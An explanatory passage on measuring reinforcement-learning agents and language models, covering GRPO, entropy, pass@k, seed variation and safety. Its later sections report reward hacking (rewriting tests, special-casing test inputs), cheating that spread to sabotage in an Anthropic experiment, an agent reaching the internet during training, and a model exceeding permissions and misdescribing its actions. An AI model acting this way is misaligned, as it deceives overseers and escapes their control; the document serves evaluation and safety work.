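An evaluator should also watch some rollouts, because a high total reward doesn't always mean that a robot does what its designers wanted. For this reason, *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) evaluates exploration, robustness and the finished policy's visible behaviour separately.

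| Training results | Disturbance tests | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The policy copes with the tested disturbances, or the tests were too mild or too similar to training | Stronger and different disturbances; a search for the worst case; new training runs if the claim concerns the algorithm |
| Good | Bad | The reward ignores safety margins or part of the real goal; the policy has overfitted to nominal conditions | Nominal test with a separate measure of success; disturbance tests of earlier checkpoints; new runs that include the disturbance |
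| Bad | Good | Exploration or added noise lowered the training score; the engineer saved the policy before a collapse; one run was lucky | Scores of frozen copies during training; fresh tests of the chosen checkpoint; more seeds if anyone will train the system again |
| Bad | Bad | The agent has not learned the task; useful rewards are too rare; the disturbance in training is too strong | Nominal test of the frozen policy; new runs without the disturbance; new runs with a more informative reward |

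## Measuring language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for the cart-pole task, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Developers first train the model to imitate text. Many then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as mathematics, programming or operating software. Most of the measures for simulated robots also apply to language models, but two problems become more serious. A model may find ways to fool the grader that provides its reward, and a model with tools can do damage during training.

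### How the training works

In each round of training, the model receives a batch of prompts and writes several answers to each. If the task involves tools, an answer is a series of actions, such as searching files and running programs. A grader scores every answer. The grader may be a program that checks the result against a known solution, a set of tests for computer code, or another language model. The learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

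A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt. It gives answer *i*, with score $r_i$, an *advantage* of

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one of eight answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers have the same score, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

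### What to record during training

| Internal measure | Failure it can reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Learning stalls or collapses | Includes reward that the model earned by cheating |
| Policy entropy | Answers become nearly identical, so the model stops trying new approaches | Also falls when the model has simply learned the task |
| Divergence from the starting model | The model drifts away from its original behaviour and may lose other skills | A large change on a few prompts hardly moves the average |
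| Gradient size | Sudden jumps can damage the model; values near zero mean that it is learning little | Near zero both when the model solves everything and when it solves nothing |
| Rate of detected cheating | The model exploits mistakes in the grader | Misses any trick that the detector does not recognise |

Developers usually measure divergence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) formula, which compares the trained model π with the starting model $\pi_0$ on answers *y* that the trained model writes:

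$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and 2 if every answer the trained model gives is about 7.4 times as likely under it as under the starting model.

To see why gradients can vanish, consider how often all the answers in a group have the same score. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the probability for *g* independent answers that are each correct with probability *p*:

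$$P(\text{no signal})=p^{\,g}+(1-p)^{g}$$

With eight answers per prompt, fewer than 1 percent of groups are useless when the chance of success, *p*, is 0.5. Half are useless at *p* = 0.083. The share is 85 percent at both *p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.98, so the engineer has to check the reward to tell whether a tiny gradient means success or failure.

The rate of detected cheating depends on both the detector and the model. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its answers and the detector catches 80 percent of these cases, so the measured rate is 8 percent. Later the model cheats in 20 percent of its answers, but with new tricks that the detector catches only 15 percent of the time. The measured rate falls to 3 percent although cheating has doubled. Reading a random sample of the answers that the detector did not flag would help reveal the increase.

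### Does entropy predict performance?

Entropy often drops sharply at the start of training, while accuracy rises. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and programming and found that one formula described the relationship in all of them:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

*R* is accuracy on validation problems and *H* is the average entropy per token, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units). The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, accuracy is 37 percent at an entropy of 0.5, 48 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero. A model at an entropy of 0.1 would therefore be able to gain only two more percentage points.

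Cui and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 36 training steps of several Qwen2.5 models and predicting their accuracy over the next 200. The typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.9 percent for mathematics and 1.2 percent for programming. At the final step, the errors were 0.5 and 1.9 percent.

The formula fits closely, but it predicts accuracy from entropy and does not predict entropy itself. To forecast accuracy at step 200, an engineer must know the entropy at that step or assume it will reach zero, which gives the ceiling *b* − *a*. Entropy and accuracy also both change steadily during training, so a good fit is weak evidence that one causes the other. It would be useful to compare the formula's forecast with one made by extending the accuracy curve alone from the same 36 steps. Cui and colleagues fitted runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling,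 and they say the relationship may not be universal.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and kept its entropy up by adding a bonus for randomness whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The ceiling in the formula therefore depends on the training method.

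They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance on seven benchmarks. A positive correlation means performance tended to be better when entropy was higher.

| Benchmark | Correlation with mean accuracy over 64 answers | Correlation with share of problems solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
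| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Jin and colleagues describe every correlation except the −0.89 as relatively weak, which understates several values around 0.6. The differences in sign matter more, since falling entropy accompanied higher average accuracy in programming but worse instruction following.

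Entropy before reinforcement learning may also help to predict the outcome. Aphale and Liu first trained versions of a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, to imitate worked solutions, with between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with 400 steps of reinforcement learning, using three seeds. The version with the longest imitation training started with the highest accuracy (18.7 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the shortest) but the lowest entropy (0.120 nats, compared with 0.227). Its best score during reinforcement learning was 48 percent of problems solved at least once in ten answers, compared with 81 percent for the version with the shortest imitation training. Over all 15 runs, the rank correlation between starting entropy and best score was 0.69.

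These are peak scores, though. A more thorough test after training, with 128 answers per problem, gave much closer estimates of 55 and 60 percent, and all five versions did worse than before reinforcement learning. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not show this pattern. Its four versions had starting entropies from 0.185 to 0.399, and all reached between 86 and 89 percent.

Aphale and Liu also tried to repair the Qwen version with the lowest entropy by using label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over all possible tokens during imitation training. In the one seed they tried, the best score during reinforcement learning fell to 21 percent, probably because much of the added randomness went to useless tokens. Raising entropy therefore does not guarantee better learning.

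*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improve performance by preventing entropy from collapsing and others by deliberately reducing it. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), which trained agents to use tools, concludes that the amount of entropy alone does not determine benchmark rankings. Entropy is most useful for comparing runs of the same model on the same data, where an unusual drop is a reason to test a checkpoint early.

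### Tests of the finished model

A test of the finished model needs *held-out tasks*, problems that were not in the training data. Keeping test problems separate from training data takes work because public problem collections overlap. Aphale and Liu compared their imitation-training problems with two standard programming tests and discarded 20.8 percent as too similar.

Training reward can rise with little effect on held-out tasks. Jin and colleagues increased the number of weight updates per batch of answers from one to as many as four. The model earned more reward in training, but its average accuracy on held-out mathematics problems improved by less than 1 percent. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 answers fell.

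*Reworded prompts* are the closest equivalent of sensor noise, because the input changes while the correct answer stays the same. Suppose an engineer writes 100 questions in five wordings each, and the model answers 80 percent of the 500 prompts correctly. It may answer 80 questions correctly in every wording and the other 20 in none, or it may miss exactly one wording of each question. The share of questions answered correctly in all five wordings distinguishes these cases, since it is 80 percent in the first and zero in the second.

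*Repeated sampling* measures how much answers to an identical prompt vary. Researchers often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers a problem correctly in 2 of 20 attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.10 and its pass@10 is 0.76. Pass@10 is relevant if a program can check ten answers and keep one that works. A user who receives a single answer needs pass@1. A company that relies on the model every day may want to know how often *all* the answers are correct. A model that is right 90 percent of the time on a problem almost always succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts, but it succeeds in all ten only 35 percent of the time.

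The engineer also has to test behaviour outside the training tasks, including skills that training may have weakened. Jin and colleagues tested their mathematics model on programming and following instructions. They also found that after training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed, so its confidence predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. For a model with tools, the tests should also cover conduct, such as whether it stays within its permissions and reports its actions truthfully.

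### Training seeds and sampling seeds

Repeating the training and repeating the questions measure different kinds of variation, as with training runs and rollouts on the cart-pole task. *Beyond Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds for MRPO, a method of training models to solve mathematics problems. MRPO first fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 unusual solutions. It then applies GRPO with an extra reward for correct answers whose internal representations are more varied, as measured by effective rank.

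They repeated the reinforcement learning stage with two more seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the average of the five benchmarks.

| Training seed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Omni-Math (hard) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main result) | 56.7 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 43.0 | 17.4 | 49.8 |
| 2025 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 44.2 | 18.5 | 48.6 |
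| 2026 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 49.4 |

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 56.7 percent is 17 correct answers and 53.3 percent is 16. The main results use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token and gives one answer per question. The seed comparison appears to use the same method, since its first row matches the main results. The AIME 2024 scores therefore differ across seeds by at most one question, and a small change in the weights could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

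In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 question, then repeated this with other sampling seeds. Average accuracy was 56.2 percent with one seed and 55.4 percent with another. Each average covers 1,920 answers, so chance alone gives a standard error of up to 1.1 points and could explain the 0.8-point difference. The agreement shows that 64 answers per question are enough to measure this model on these questions, but not that another training run would produce an equally good model.

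The variation between training seeds also affects how to interpret the paper's other results. The full method had a mean score of 49.8 percent, compared with 49.0 percent without the extra reward for varied representations. Wang and colleagues conclude that this reward is indispensable, but 49.0 lies within the range of the full method's three seeds. The advantage over plain GRPO, which scored 46.0 percent, is more convincing because all three seeds scored at least 2.6 points higher. However, Wang and colleagues report only one result for plain GRPO, so its variation between runs is unknown.

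A better design would train both methods with several seeds and sample 64 answers per question from each final model. Thirty questions would still be few for a claim about mathematics in general. If they were a random sample of possible questions, a score near 55 percent would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### Reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward without doing the intended task. A model asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests might instead rewrite the tests, or make the program recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. If this is the only answer in a group of eight to pass, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real repair would, and the next update makes the trick more likely.

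The reward curve cannot show the problem, because the grader marks answers that trick it as successes. Here are the percentages of each kind of answer in two invented training runs.

| Training step | Run A: real solutions | Run A: tricks | Run B: real solutions | Run B: tricks | Reward in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 200 | 70 | 0 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
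| 300 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Every statistic that uses only the reward curve, including dispersion, drawdown and time to a threshold, is identical for the two runs. Repeating run B with new seeds might not help, because the model could learn the same trick each time. The engineer needs a second measure of success that the model cannot influence, such as hidden tests or having people read a sample of the solutions.

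Cheating on one task may also lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. In an experiment reported in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a model information about ways to cheat. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own production training that were open to such tricks. During training, they tracked how often the model cheated. They also tested whether it would cooperate with malicious users, sabotage research code or behave badly in other situations that had little to do with passing programming tests.

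The model behaved worse in these tests when it learned to cheat in training, so the rate of cheating on the programming tasks was also a warning sign of bad behaviour outside them. Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. A chat-only evaluation would have missed it. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat, the experiment shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

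### Harm during training

A language model's behaviour during training matters in itself if the model has tools that let it contact outside systems or change files, because deleting the model afterwards doesn't undo what it did. The same is true of a controller that keeps learning while it runs a power network, but not of a cart-pole agent, whose mistakes in training affect only a simulated pole.

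According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work without internet access reached a public chatbot during training on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

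No test of a finished model could have prevented this, because the model was still in training. The useful measures are how often an agent exceeds its limits, how serious each case is, how long it takes to detect, and how long it takes to stop the run. Here most of the delay came after the alert, so a faster detector would have saved at most 15 minutes.

Even rare behaviour is likely to occur during training, because the model produces so many answers. If an agent never exceeds its limits in 10,000 tests before training, its true rate of violations could still be about 3 in 10,000. Cui and colleagues collected 4,096 answers in each round of training. With 3 violations per 10,000 answers, 200 such rounds would contain about 250 violations, even if training did not make them more common.

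OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it says was a different model, in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company shelved the release because tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do without checking with the user. In some tests, it also described its actions inaccurately.

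The new model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks could therefore have favoured it, even if it exceeded its permissions to finish them. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model was than its predecessor, or whether chance could explain the difference.
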